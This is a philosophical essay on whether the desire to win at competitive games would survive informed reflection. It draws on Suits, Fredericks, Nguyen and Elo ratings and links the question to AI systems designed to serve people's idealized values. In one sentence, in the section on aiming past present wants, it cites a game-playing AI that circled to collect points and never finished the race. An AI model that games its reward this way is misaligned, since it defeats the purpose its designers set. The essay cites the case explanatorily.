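# Competitive Games, Sport and the Wish to Win: Would It Survive Reflection?

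## The question and the terms it needs

In a competitive game, people try to do better than one another under rules they have all accepted. For example, two friends who play chess every week each try hard to win. At most one of them can win a given game, and the loser goes home annoyed, yet both would be sorry to stop playing.

Philosophers disagree about how to judge people like these two. The wish to win is a wish to come out ahead of somebody, and Rachel Fredericks (2018) argues in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* that people should try to have fewer wishes of that kind, because they feed competition, which does a good deal of harm. Bernard Suits (2014), in *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, thought that playing games was a central part of the ideal of human existence, and that people in utopia would spend their time on it. If he is even roughly right, clear-headed people who knew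 all the facts would still try to beat each other, so it seems that they would keep at least some of their desires to outdo other people.

The question is whether the wish to win would survive reflection. It matters in practice because some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed building systems that serve what people would want on reflection, rather than what they want now. Anyone building such a system would need to know whether it should serve the wish to win.

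### Wanting a thing for itself, and wanting it as a means

We want a thing as a means when we want it for what it leads to, and for itself when we want it regardless of what it leads to. A rough test is to imagine that the thing no longer leads to the further result and ask whether we would still want it. Suppose one of the two friends spends her Tuesday evenings studying a book of chess openings. If she would stop on learning that the book did nothing for her play, she wants the study as a means. But she would keep up the weekly game even if it never brought her any money or reputation, so she wants the game for itself. People often want the same thing in both ways at once.

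It is harder to tell whether the chess player wants to win as a means or as an end. She may want to win because the loser pays for the drinks, because a win shows that she is improving, or for no further reason. Fredericks adds that people want things under some descriptions and not under others. She usually wants a cup of coffee as "a tasty beverage" and not as "a caffeinated drink", since caffeine makes her jittery. The same is true of things people want as ends, so even if the chess player wants to win for its own sake, she might want it as "beating him" or as "playing well enough to beat him", and she might feel differently about the two if she thought them over.

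People can also come to want something for itself that they first wanted only as a means. Money is the classic example. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but that people come to want it intensely for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. G. E. Moore objected to this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, yet he conceded that people desire money too. Mill tried to reconcile these claims by calling the money part of the person's happiness, but Moore thought they still plainly contradicted each other. Moore was objecting to Mill's theory of value, and his objection doesn't undermine the observation that people can come to want money for itself.

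Points can influence people in a similar way. Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, studied what happens when people earn a token that has no value of its own and then trade it for something they want. AcaWiki's summary, *Medium maximization*, describes one of the experiments. Students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio, and about three quarters chose the shorter job. A second group faced nearly the same choice, except that the six-minute job earned 60 points and the seven-minute job earned 100. Anything from 50 to 99 points could be exchanged for vanilla, while pistachio required 100. More than half of this group chose the longer job and got pistachio, though the extra 40 points had no other use and most students in the first group had passed over that flavour. The experiment shows that points with no value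 of their own can change what people work for. It doesn't show that anyone wanted points for their own sake, since the students may have taken the bigger number as a sign of the better deal.

A chess rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known system in the 1950s. According to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, such ratings depend only on game results and the relative strength of the opponents, and players can manipulate them. In 1997 an unknown player named Claude Bloodgood ranked second on the United States federation's list with a rating of 2789. He was in prison, and had gained hundreds of points by organizing many events among a small pool of low-rated inmates.

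Most players never go that far, but ratings clearly affect their behavior. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, analyzed 133 million games played by 70,000 people on an internet chess server. Among players who had just won a game, those who landed slightly above their previous best rating were 20 percent more likely to stop playing for at least an hour than those who landed slightly below it. Anderson told Knowledge at Wharton that players who set a new best are excited and don't want their rating to drop again, but that this may be exactly the wrong moment to stop, since they are playing their best chess.

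Anderson and Green found a jump of the same relative size when a rating passed a multiple of 100. Nobody becomes a noticeably better player between 1599 and 1601. Someone who cared about the rating only as a measure of skill would have little reason to protect it by not playing. There are other explanations, though. The server displays ratings publicly, so a player might want a high one to earn other people's respect, and reaching a target is also a natural point to stop playing.

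The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the general pattern value capture. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) proposes that it happens when a person whose values are rich or still forming enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, typically a number, and lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he puts it more briefly: "the simplified version takes over." His opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. His main example, taken from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the ranking of American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking them, applicants had to find out what different schools were for, and in doing so many worked out what they wanted from a legal career.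 Once the rankings existed, a majority seemed to care directly about getting into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

Nguyen does not object to using a number. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may look at school rankings because a highly ranked school will give her influence, and then choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. She is using the ranking as a means, since she is willing to give up a higher rank for better training. In Nguyen's terms, she keeps the proxy under control because she checks it from time to time against what she cares about.

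A desire's history doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Mill used the love of money to explain how people come to love virtue, which he thought starts as a means to happiness and becomes part of it, and he approved of that change. Nguyen describes a closely related change and finds it alarming. The chess player's wish to win may well have started as a means to a parent's praise, but that leaves open whether she would keep it after thinking it through.

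### Three terms

A *positional desire* is a desire for relative standing, such as the desire to win, to outrank someone or to be the best. Its object is a *positional good*, one whose possession or worth depends on how one stands relative to others. Fredericks's term, *exclusionary desire*, is narrower and covers wanting something under a description that makes it logically impossible for others to have it too. Wanting the gold medal in the women's modern pentathlon at the next Olympics is exclusionary, unlike wanting a personal best. Wanting a place in the top ten is positional but not exclusionary, since nine other people can have one too.

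*Informed reflection* is an idealized process in which a person knows the relevant facts and thinks them through without error. A desire *survives* informed reflection if the person would still have it at the end. No one has done this in full, but people often do smaller versions of it. Fredericks, for example, badly wanted furry pets as a child. The death of a guinea pig weakened the desire, and thinking about what pets experience and the environmental harm they cause, among other things, later removed almost all of what remained.

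An *idealized-values target* is a goal for an AI that its designers define by what people would want after informed reflection, rather than by what they want now. The best-known version is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which proposes that a very powerful AI should begin from what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", with several further conditions. In its simplest illustration, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

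### Why aim past what people want now

The obvious alternative is to build an AI that does as it is told. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers the options and finds problems with each. An AI that obeys literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. One system, trained to maximize its score in the computer game CoastRunners, kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. An AI that understood what people meant would do better, but people can mean to do something foolish or cruel. Designers might instead have the AI infer people's preferences from their behavior, but it would then pick up their addictions. It would also pick up what Gabriel calls adaptive preferences. People who have had little often learn to want little, and an AI that took their modest wishes at face value would help keep them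 in that position.

Some of this already matters in practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that giving users what their clicks suggest they want is not enough, since people can click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, includes a mild form of the same idea. It distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and accepts a user's reliance on the model where the user "would endorse [it] on reflection". In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Yudkowsky had a broader reason for looking beyond present wishes. Practices that seemed normal to earlier generations, such as slavery, now horrify people, and some of today's will presumably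 look as bad later. An AI that made present wishes permanent could make those mistakes permanent too.

Suppose the friend who is losing slips out of the room with his phone and asks a chess program for the next move. Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, so he gets a good move and wins. If he had thought for a minute, he would have realized that he wanted to beat his friend at chess, and that winning with the program's help wouldn't count as beating him.

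So far the idealized target seems to suit the chess players. But Gabriel gives another reason not to simply serve the preferences people have, which is that some are malicious, and people sometimes want to see others fail. A player who wants to win this week's game wants something she can have only if her friend loses, so a filter meant to exclude malicious preferences might exclude hers too.

### The argument

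The case for protecting such a wish runs as follows.

1. People who reflected with full information would go on playing competitive games.
2. To play a competitive game is to want to win.
3. Winning is relative: one player wins only by doing better than another.
4. So some positional desires survive informed reflection.
5. An idealized-values target should protect what survives.
6. So an idealized-values target should protect some positional desires.

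Step 4 rests on the first three steps, and step 6 rests on steps 4 and 5. To protect a desire means at least to leave people able to have it and act on it. The argument needs only some desires of this kind to survive reflection, so it would be unaffected if reflection removed most snobbery and envy. Some standard theory also supports the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) presents Suits's analysis, according to which winning is one of the goals that every game has, and nobody can achieve it outside a game.

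Still, each of the four premises is open to doubt. Against premise 1, fully informed people might keep playing chess but stop competing, and play for fun or for a personal best instead, as Fredericks thinks athletes could. Premise 2 may be wrong about what players want, because someone can adopt the aim of winning for an evening, for the sake of the struggle, and not care about the win beyond that. Against premise 3, even if only one friend can win, what she wants in winning might be something both of them could have, such as a hard problem well solved. And premise 5 may put too much weight on survival, since full information is compatible with any end, as Gabriel notes following Hume, including harming other people.

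## In what sense winning is relative

Only one of the two friends can win a given game, but both can play it well. If what they really want is to play well, their wish to win is less relative than it looks. Before deciding whether this is so, it helps to know what makes something a positional good, a term that economists and philosophers have used for three different things.

### Three meanings of "positional good"

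The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without quite defining it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, infers from the book that he meant scarce goods whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. For example, nobody can paint another Rembrandt, a leadership job loses much of its appeal when several people share it, and an undiscovered beach is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists have found it. Because supply cannot grow with demand, these goods go to the people who rank highest in something else, usually money, which is presumably why Hirsch called them positional. This can happen without anyone caring about rank, as when people bid against each other for a house by the sea only because they want to swim.

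Robert Frank defines a positional good as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, and most economists now follow his usage. Tailors could make any number of suits, but a suit that looked smart last year would still look shabby beside better ones. Such comparisons need not involve status. In Tyssedal's example, a pair of headphones can sound worse after its owner has tried a better pair.

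Most philosophers use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 definition of a positional good, as a good whose absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Education is one of their main examples, since a degree helps a job applicant less when most other applicants have one too. They also count health because, although people mostly want it for its own sake, healthy people have an advantage in competing for jobs.

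Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's idea is the more basic one. Rank in education matters because attractive jobs are scarce. If three such jobs go to the most educated of ten people, halving all the gaps in education doesn't change who gets them. If everyone had exactly the same education, employers would need some other way to choose, but seven people would still go without.

First place in a tournament consists in rank, whereas a degree owes only part of its worth to rank, and this difference bears on the wish to win. A graduate still has her degree after everyone else gets one, though it is worth less. A tournament leader loses first place altogether when someone overtakes her. Both are positional goods if we define a positional good as one whose possession or worth depends on relative standing. First place is also positional in Hirsch's sense, since the top places in any ranking are, in Frank's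 words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

Like first place, a win at chess can go to only one player, however good the town's players become. Its worth may vary too, since beating a strong player means more than beating a weak one. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, borrows a distinction from Tammy Harel Ben Shahar between cardinal positional goods, where the size of the gap matters, and ordinal ones, where only the ranking does. Money in a housing market is cardinal, because a buyer who is outbid by a little can settle for the next street. Victory is ordinal, because a player who loses by a single pawn has lost as completely as one who never got his pieces out.

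### Exclusionary desires

Fredericks distinguishes exclusionary desires from similar ones with other examples besides the gold medal and the personal best. Wanting the highest grades in the class is exclusionary, but wanting straight As is not. Wanting a grandchild is not exclusionary either, unless the person wants to be the first of their friends to have one.

Satisfying an exclusionary desire shuts other people out as a matter of logic, not just because something is scarce. If someone who wants a cottage on a short stretch of coast gets it, she will probably keep somebody else from having one, but only because the coast is short. Her desire is for a positional good in Hirsch's sense, but it is not exclusionary.

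Because whether a desire is exclusionary depends on how its object is described, a person can sometimes drop an exclusionary desire and go on pursuing the same thing. A student may want to ace a test in order to "outperform my peers" or to "confirm that I understand the course material". She could do the second even if nobody else took the test. A win is harder to redescribe in this way. The chess player may want to beat her friend as proof that she has understood her book of openings. Wanting that proof isn't exclusionary, since he could have it too. But if only a win will convince her, she can get her proof tonight only if he loses.

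### Why a contest need not be zero-sum

Drissen argues that competition of this sort, though often called zero-sum, hardly ever is, because the gains and losses rarely add up to exactly zero. In her example, Ana and Ben both want to lead their political party, Ana having dreamed of it all her life and Ben being less passionate. If Ana's victory is worth 5 to her, Ben may lose 1, or in another case 10. The total can be positive or negative, but in every case she gains only because he loses. Drissen proposes calling such contests "win-lose" instead. She allows that pure status might be zero-sum if it could be separated from everything else, but people get status from a job, a house or a title, which also affects their lives in other ways.

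Chess results are strictly zero-sum if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, but the value of the evening to the two friends need not be. Suppose that each gets 4 from playing, whatever happens, and that winning adds 3 while losing takes away 2. The winner ends on 7 and the loser on 2, while staying at home would have given both 0. Drissen says that in a win-lose contest nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. That is true of the result, because once the game has started, neither friend can improve their own result except at the other's expense. But both are still better off than if they had not played, and only because of the 4 that each gets regardless of who wins.

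If the playing itself is worth only 1, the loser ends up with −1 and would have done better to stay at home that night. But if the two players are evenly matched, each wins half the time and averages 1.5 an evening, so both still gain from playing regularly.

The value of playing depends on the competition, though. Nguyen, in *Competition as Cooperation*, describes games as mechanisms for transforming competition into cooperation, and holds that the cooperation only works because the players compete. If her friend stopped trying to win, the chess player would have a duller evening. Nguyen also thinks that other philosophers of sport have credited this transformation too much to the players' attitudes.

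A contest can also leave everyone worse off. Hirsch thought this was the usual outcome of competition for scarce goods, since people spend more and more and end up where they started. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," he wrote. Two players who give up sleep and savings to win the same club championship may illustrate his point.

Effort can improve everyone's play in a tournament, but it can't raise their average score. In a chess round robin with eight players, everyone plays everyone else once, which makes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 games. Each game is worth one point, split if drawn, so the players share 28 points and average 3.5 each. If all eight hire coaches and study through the winter, they will play better chess in the spring but still share 28 points. They can't all finish above the average, though seven of them can: if one player loses every game and the rest draw with one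 another, seven finish on 4 and the last on 0. All eight could also tie on 3.5, which would satisfy those who wanted a share of first place but not those who wanted it alone.

Elo ratings are relative in the same way. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a draw again counts as half a point. For a player rated 200 points above her opponent, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games she can expect roughly 76 points to his 24. Now add 300 to both ratings. A player on 1500 and one on 1300 become a player on 1800 and one on 1600, the gap is still 200, and E is still 0.76. If the two friends improve at the same rate, their chess gets better and their results against each other stay the same.

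The difference in ratings also affects whether the weekly game is good for both friends. A player rated 400 points below his opponent has an expected score of 1/11. Suppose he wins one evening in eleven and loses the rest, and the playing itself is worth only 1 to him. He then gets 4 from the win and −1 from each of the ten losses, an average of about −0.5 an evening. He would be better off if he learned to enjoy losing more or found another opponent.

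### Five things a player might want

When people say that the chess player wants to win, they may have any of five wants in mind.

She may just want to win this game. That want is positional, and it is exclusionary for tonight because only one of the friends can win. But they play every week, and over fifty weeks each could win twenty-five times. People who take turns winning can both get much of what they want.

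Wanting to be better than her friend is different, because a single result doesn't settle who is better. If he is rated 200 points lower, he will still score about a quarter of the available points, so he can win on plenty of Tuesdays while remaining the weaker player. This want is positional too, and a fair share of the weekly wins will give little comfort to someone who mainly wants to be better. The two could swap places over some years, if he improved while she got rusty.

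Being the best is even harder to share, because it has to be shared among more people. A club of forty could have a different champion every year for forty years, but probably the same few people will win most of the titles and most members will never be the best. The wish to be the best is easier to satisfy in a smaller group, which may be one reason tournaments have age groups and rating sections.

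The wish to be admired for winning is harder to classify. Admiration itself isn't scarce in the way first place is, since spectators can admire both players and sometimes prefer a brave loser to a dull winner. But she can't be admired for beating him unless she beats him, and if she wants to be admired more than he is, her desire is again exclusionary. Tyssedal treats high status as a positional good on both Hirsch's definition and Frank's. People can think well of someone without giving her high status, so it matters a good deal whether she wants their good opinion or high status.

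Finally, she may want to play well by a fixed standard, for example to get through a whole game without a blunder. That wish isn't positional at all, because both friends can fulfil it on the same evening, every week. She doesn't need him to lose, though she does need him to challenge her, since blunders are easy to avoid against someone who sets no problems.

If that last want were the only one of the five to survive reflection, the two friends would give the argument no support.

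### Winning without beating anyone

According to premise 3, one player wins only by doing better than another. Golf seems to be a counterexample. A golfer alone on the course can beat par, the number of strokes that a good player should need, and four golfers can all beat it on the same afternoon. Par is arguably a comparison too, since it depends on what good golfers can do, but once the club has printed the number on the card, it doesn't change with how well anyone else plays that day. If the same four golfers put up a prize for the lowest score, only one of them can win it outright.

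Mountaineers often have no opponent either. *Games* (Watson 2019) quotes Suits's definition of a game, which requires only that people pursue a goal under rules that forbid more efficient means, and that they accept the rules because these make the activity possible. A climber who could have taken a helicopter to the summit meets that definition without having anyone to beat. Others can reach the summit later, so only a climber who wants to be first wants something the others can't have.

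Cooperative board games are the clearest case of winning without anyone losing, because people use the word "win" for them without hesitation. In *Pandemic*, the players work together to cure four diseases before time runs out, and they either all win or all lose.

So premise 3 is false of winning in general. It is safe if it covers only competitive games, where it is close to a definition, because Fredericks follows the writer Alfie Kohn in taking competition to mean that people pursue a goal they cannot all achieve. But this restriction makes premise 1 harder to defend. Reflective people must now go on playing competitive games, not just games of some kind, and solitary golfers, climbers and *Pandemic* players are no evidence that they would.

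Dziura (1995), then a high-school student with a newspaper column in Virginia, tried some cooperative games on a group of local teenagers. They liked a version of volleyball in which anyone who hit the ball ducked under the net and joined the other side. Simon Says without elimination went less well because nobody could tell when it was over, and during a linked-arms version of soccer one exasperated thirteen-year-old offered three dollars to play something competitive. One afternoon at a recreation center doesn't establish much about whether people would be content with cooperative games, and some of the trouble came from players who weren't used to cooperating.

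Better evidence might come from places where people play for a draw. The best-known case is the Gahuku-Gama in the Eastern Highlands of New Guinea, whom the anthropologist Kenneth Read observed between 1950 and 1952, after the Australian administration had banned feuding. *A Continuation of Warfare by Sportive Means* (Schwoerer, 2020) quotes his account. A group that had been wronged would challenge the offenders to football. The offenders began with one goal, which stood for the wrong, and the other side tried to equal their score without passing it. Each side could have thirty men, and the contest sometimes lasted several days. It ended when the elders of both groups decided that the scores were even.

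Claude Lévi-Strauss made the case famous. In a passage that Watson quotes, he says the Gahuku-Gama play as many matches as it takes for both sides to reach the same score, and he compares this to a ritual because only one outcome is acceptable. In Read's account, however, the players fought so much that careful scoring was almost impossible, and the tie depended largely on the elders' judgment.

The Tangu, also of New Guinea, play a game called taketak. As Dziura describes it, two teams spin tops made of dried fruit at coconut spines stuck in the ground and try to finish equal, so a team may sometimes have to miss. Her account is second-hand, but it fits what the anthropologist Kenelm Burridge wrote about the Tangu in the 1950s. He described a man called Kwaling who lost out because he was too good for his nearest rival and so could not maintain "equivalence" with him.

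Schwoerer gives reasons to doubt that these people had no wish to win. Between 2004 and 2006 he interviewed older men from other groups in the Eastern Highlands about the football of their youth. Tairora and Fore men told him that a game could end only when both sides had scored the same number of goals. The Fore kept track by tying a knot in a string for every goal they let in and untying it when they scored one back. Yet in January 1958 the Tairora village of Bibeori played Dosara after two Bibeori men had enticed away women betrothed to Dosara men. Bibeori scored five goals without conceding any, and the enraged Dosara men fetched bows they had hidden behind the field. Seven people were wounded. Among the Auyana, a little closer to the colonial station, the side with more goals took the disputed land or the disputed woman. Elsewhere in Papua New Guinea, Trobriand Islanders have a form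 of cricket in which the home team always wins, so a side can win without having done better than its opponents.

Read thought that two principles conflicted in the Highlands. Groups tried to show their strength by outdoing one another, but those that wanted to stay on friendly terms had to hold back enough to remain equals. On this view, the players of Bibeori had the ordinary wish to win, and the custom of playing to a tie existed partly to restrain it.

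The wish to finish level is also a wish about relative standing. An injured village could not satisfy it by scoring a fixed number of goals, such as three, because the number it needed depended on the other side's score. But one side can be level only if the other is too, so the wish is positional without being exclusionary. People might keep it on reflection even if they had lost all interest in beating anybody.

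## Suits's argument that people in utopia would play games

The best-known support for premise 1, that people would go on playing competitive games after reflection, comes from Suits's picture of utopia. Suits, who taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote *The Grasshopper* as a dialogue in which the grasshopper of Aesop's fable defends a life of play to his disciples. The grasshopper counts many more things as games than most people would, including carpentry, so the definition of a game has to come before the argument.

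### What counts as a game

Suits's definition of playing a game has three parts, which golf illustrates. A golfer wants her ball to end up in a hole in the ground. Suits calls this the *prelusory goal* (from *ludus*, Latin for play), because someone who had never heard of golf could describe it or bring it about. The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. The golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, though that would be quicker and more reliable than hitting it with a club. She also has the *lusory attitude*: she accepts these rules just because they make golf possible. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

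Once she has accepted the rules, the golfer tries to take as few strokes as they allow. Someone who secretly nudges the ball into the hole with his foot reaches the prelusory goal but doesn't win, since in Suits's view a person can't win a game without playing it, or play it without obeying its rules. The same is true of the friend who slips out to consult a chess program. Suits also describes a "trifler", who makes only legal chess moves but pursues some aim of his own instead of trying to win. Suits thinks the trifler isn't properly playing chess either.

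The definition needs its third part because people often use slow methods without playing anything. Thomas Hurka, in the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas' *Games and the Good*, describes a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He would gladly be rid of the obstacle, so he isn't playing a game. A golfer who plays only for prize money is a harder case. She may have no interest in golf for itself, but she accepts the rules in order to play golf, because playing is how she gets paid. So she has the lusory attitude, and Suits can say that she is playing.

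Philosophers have criticized Suits's definition as both too narrow and too broad. Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of a concept that nobody can define, because he thought that games share no single feature and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. One of his examples was ring-a-ring-a-roses, in which children dance in a circle and then fall down, with no goal that the rules make harder to reach. Suits replied that this isn't a game, because the children are following a script, as people do in a play or a ceremony. He did count cops and robbers as a game, where the children have parts to act but nobody has fixed the ending.

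Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, discusses an example of the opposite sort, from Hurka's co-author John Tasioulas. An army that obeys humanitarian law gives up some potentially efficient ways of winning, such as torturing prisoners and bombing civilians, so its war seems to be a game. Yorke thinks that Suits may have to accept this. But Suits had already considered a runner who would rather lose a race than kill a child, and he said that this isn't what makes the race a game. She spares the child because killing him would be wrong. The race is a game because she also refuses to cut across the infield, since otherwise there would be no race. A decent army likewise spares its prisoners because torturing them would be wrong, not in order to have a war.

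### How Suits gets to a life of games

In the fable, the ant works through the summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper has nothing to eat. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. He defines working as doing things for the sake of something else, and playing as doing things for their own sake. He wrote in 1984 that "we work so that we won't have to work". If he is right, it makes sense to ask what people would do if they no longer had to work.

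Suits imagines a utopia by taking away one need after another. First, machines do all the work, and people operate them by thought alone. Yachts and diamonds are as easy to come by as breadfruit in Tahiti, and since nobody has to compete for goods, nobody needs a government to settle claims to them. Next, people have solved all their problems with one another, and some new therapy or drug cures every psychic disturbance. No one harms anyone, so morality has no use, just as revolutionaries would have nothing to do in the society they were fighting for. Finally, people have acquired all the knowledge there is, so they have nothing left to inquire into.

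Suits thinks art would disappear along with these needs, because people in utopia would have none of the hopes, fears and triumphs that art is about. He thinks love and friendship would survive only in a weak form, since friends would have little to admire in each other or share.

Suits calls the problem that remains the Alexandrian condition, after Alexander the Great, who ran out of worlds to conquer. A scientist who has solved a great problem often feels let down and wants another one, and in utopia there are no others. Suits later predicted that people in this position would die or go mad from boredom. They need to make an effort at something, but they can get everything else they need without effort. They can therefore make an effort only by setting themselves obstacles they could have avoided, which by Suits's definition is playing a game. He concludes that game playing is the only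 occupation left for them, and that a life of it is the ideal of existence.

Suits gives two examples, John Striver and William Seeker. Striver has grown tired of having everything on demand and takes up carpentry. He could have a house by thinking of one, but he prefers to build it because carpentry takes skill. A finished house is his prelusory goal, and he accepts a rule against getting it by telepathy because without the rule he would have no carpentry to do. Seeker does the same with knowledge. The computers could tell him any scientific truth he liked, but he wants to find it out for himself, like someone doing a crossword who won't look at the answers.

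Once people take up such games, much of what they had lost comes back. They can admire one another's skill, so they can be friends. Artists have material again, because players feel "the joy of victory" and "the bitterness of defeat". Suits suggests that even morality may return, in the form of sportsmanship.

People in Suits's utopia might still build houses, grow wheat and work in laboratories, much as they do now. Yorke calls these pursuits games by default, because where nobody has to do anything, any effort meets Suits's definition. Suits expected people to move on from them. In *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel published after his death in 2007, he compares the old jobs to methadone, which would help people through their withdrawal from work. After that they would want "sports and games unthought of today", and he urged his readers to start inventing some so that they would be ready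 if utopia arrived.

Suits's broad definition of a game makes his argument more plausible, but it also weakens the conclusion. If carpentry and farming count as games, he has shown little more than that people with no needs would still want to do something hard. That is easy to believe, but it gives no reason to think they would prefer chess to growing wheat.

Yorke also notices a tension between Suits's definition of a game and his utopia. Suits defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. But people who must play games or go mad aren't obviously playing voluntarily, and the obstacles have become necessary to their sanity. Yorke answers that they do have a choice, because they can always give up their machines and go back to working for a living. That seems right, though a choice between games, toil and madness is narrower than the one an ordinary golfer makes.

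### People who can't bear to learn that they are playing

*The Grasshopper* closes with a vision of utopia's fate. The Strivers and the Seekers decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves, and then everybody else, that a house built by hand is better than one built by the machines, and that scientists need to solve the old problems again. They ban the machines. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital to human survival, and people play games only to fill the gaps between serious tasks. Suits imagines that if someone could convince them that they had been playing all along, they would feel that their lives had been "a mere stage play or empty dream" and vanish on the spot.

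This makes it awkward to use Suits to support premise 1. The people in the vision can carry on only as long as they don't know that their whole life is a game, and informed reflection would surely reveal that to them. So if Suits is right about them, reflection would end the life of games.

Suits seems to have blamed habit for people's rejection of utopia. In *Return of the Grasshopper* he says that people keep finding utopia and throwing it away because their "ant obsessiveness" reasserts itself. Perhaps people feel that a life without useful work is worthless only because they have always had to work. If so, fuller reflection might free them from the feeling. But reflection might instead confirm it, since wanting to be of use to somebody isn't obviously a mistake. By 1984 Suits expected that people who could learn to enjoy utopian games would live happily and the rest would die out. This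 is a weaker claim than saying that everyone would choose such a life on reflection.

The two friends who play chess every week are better placed than the people in the vision, because they have never believed that humanity's survival depends on their game. They know that it is a game and that little comes of it, and they play anyway. Reflection might affect their wish to play in other ways, but they have no comforting illusion about chess for it to destroy.

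### Whether games are the ideal

Hurka admires Suits's definition but thinks he claims too much for games. He agrees that playing them is good in itself, because difficult activities are valuable and so is loving them for their difficulty, but he thinks many other things are about as good. Suits's utopians could play at farming or medicine by doing everything that farmers and doctors do today. But if somebody could produce the food or cure the disease by pushing a button, the players wouldn't be meeting needs that would otherwise go unmet. Hurka thinks meeting such needs is an important good, which Suits's utopia lacks because it is perfect. He compares G. E. Moore's remark that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Such a world might still be the best one on balance, and Hurka accepts that the same could be true of Suits's utopia, where people would have pleasure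 and knowledge as well as games.

Hurka's more modest view is enough for premise 1, which requires people to go on playing but not to give up everything else. It also avoids a weakness in Suits's method, which was to eliminate the other candidates until only games were left, since the last candidate left need not be the best. Suits himself seems to have been unsure whether a life of games was the best one. In *The Grasshopper* he calls it the ideal of existence, but he later wrote that his utopia was "not a state of affairs that is ideally desirable", only one that was logically inevitable. Yorke thinks that Suits contradicted himself and that the earlier, more ambitious claim is more interesting.

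Suits struck out inquiry, among other things, and mathematicians now have a practical reason to ask whether he was right to. In September 2026 Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, himself included, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI systems can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. If mathematicians only wanted the answers, anyone who kept looking for them by hand would be in William Seeker's position, and mathematics would be turning into a game. But the signatories hold that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. People still have to isolate the ideas in a machine's proof, connect them with earlier work and eventually put them into a form that students can learn. On this view, a mathematician who works through a solved problem still faces a necessary obstacle, since she doesn't yet understand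 the solution. Some mathematicians quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* thought that AI might surpass people at every mathematical task, but denied that this would change why people want to do mathematics. Suits could reply that people in his utopia have all knowledge, understanding included, though such a utopia is much further off than machines that prove theorems.

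### Yorke's dilemma

Yorke's more general objection is a dilemma. If the games of utopia are much like ours, they could hardly keep people interested forever, and Suits himself feared that utopia would be an "endless and endlessly boring summer". If the games are very different from ours, we can't know what they are like, because people who have never needed anything would have a culture we can't imagine, and we have no good reason to adopt their way of life as our ideal.

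The first alternative is worse if a very long life must become boring. Yorke discusses Bernard Williams's argument that an immortal's life will sooner or later repeat itself if her character stays the same. If her character changes enough to prevent this, Williams thought, she will lose her old projects along with her old character, and she has no reason to care about the person who replaces her. Sophie-Grace Chappell answers that someone is justifiably bored with one thing only if something else doesn't bore her. If that is right, a utopian who was sick of chess would have to be interested in something else, and it would be very unlikely for everyone to be bored with everything. It's also unclear whether Suits's utopians are immortal, since he says elsewhere in the book that time is finite for all of us.

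*The Grasshopper* also suggests a way out of the dilemma. Most familiar games are closed, meaning that they end when a player reaches a goal, such as checkmate in chess. But Suits also describes open games, which have no such goal. Children playing make-believe try to keep the story going, and people kicking a beanbag around a circle try to keep it in the air. We already play open games, so they aren't beyond our imagination, and they might last longer than chess would because they can change as they go along. People could even treat inventing new games as an open game, with each player setting problems for the others.

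This answers the objection that we can't know what utopian games would be like, but it doesn't show that anyone would care about them for thousands of years. A person may understand how to keep a beanbag in the air and still want to stop after twenty minutes. Inventing games seems more promising, since people have done it for a very long time without running out of new ones, but nobody has had to fill a whole life with it alone.

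The two friends play chess one evening a week, and their reasons for playing would be just as good if chess were certain to bore them after three hundred years. Open games raise a different worry for them. Suits thought that open games were essentially cooperative and that our own culture leans toward closed ones. Yorke connects this with another of Suits's remarks, that our culture is based on scarcity whereas the culture of utopia would be based on plenty. If the connection holds, the games best suited to utopia may be ones that nobody wins.

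### From difficulty to rivalry

John Striver wants to build a house. Suits thinks people in utopia have a reason to take up such pursuits because they are hard. But people can love difficulty without wanting to beat anybody, and premise 1 is about competitive games. Striver might be just as pleased with his house if all his neighbours built better ones.

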